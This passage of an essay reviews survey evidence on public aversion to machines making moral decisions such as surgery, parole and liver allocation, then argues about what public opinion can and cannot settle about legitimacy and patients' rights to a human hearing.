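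For *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked participants in the US and Canada to read about a decision made by either a machine or a person, and to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make it. In the surgery cases, an injured child would probably be paralysed without an operation that had a 5% chance of killing him.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
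|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, after which the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, after which the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants preferred the human even when the machine's decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines were less able to think and feel. Of 100 people asked who should decide on the surgery, 4 chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with the machine's advice.

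Accuracy could change participants' minds, but only when they saw the doctor and the machine side by side. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine, compared with 72% when the machine's rate was 95%. When other participants rated a single decision-maker, a 95% success rate made no clear difference, even for the doctor. People may find it hard to judge a success rate without another to compare it with.

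More recent research also suggests that accuracy is not enough. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies from 2025 with 2,604 participants. They distrusted AI moral advisers, especially those that gave utilitarian advice. Yet *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports a survey in which 92.9% said that patients with a better predicted chance of survival should have priority for a liver, though only about a quarter would use predictions of criminal behaviour. People may therefore accept a rule for saving more lives but still not want moral advice from a machine that reasons that way.

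### What opinion can and cannot show

Public opinion matters to a transplant service because the public supplies the organs. In the British survey, 10.5% said they would be less likely to donate if AI allocated livers. The liver scheme's simulation had 629 donors, so a 10.5% fall would have meant 66 fewer. By comparison, the benefit score avoided 45 deaths or removals from the list. The real effect on donation could be much smaller, because some of those respondents might not have donated anyway and others might still donate.

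People's opinions are also some evidence of whether machine decisions are disrespectful, because what counts as disrespectful depends partly on custom. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision may come to seem old-fashioned, and that today's children may find machine decisions ordinary. If so, those decisions might no longer insult anyone. Susienka could reply that people can get used to degrading treatment that is still unacceptable, and a survey cannot show which of them is right.

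A majority cannot give up a claim that belongs to someone else. If 69% of the public accept automated allocation, their support helps make the policy legitimate, but a patient who wants a hearing may still have a right to one. Equally, if most people preferred a less accurate doctor, their preference would not answer the complaint of a patient who died as a result.
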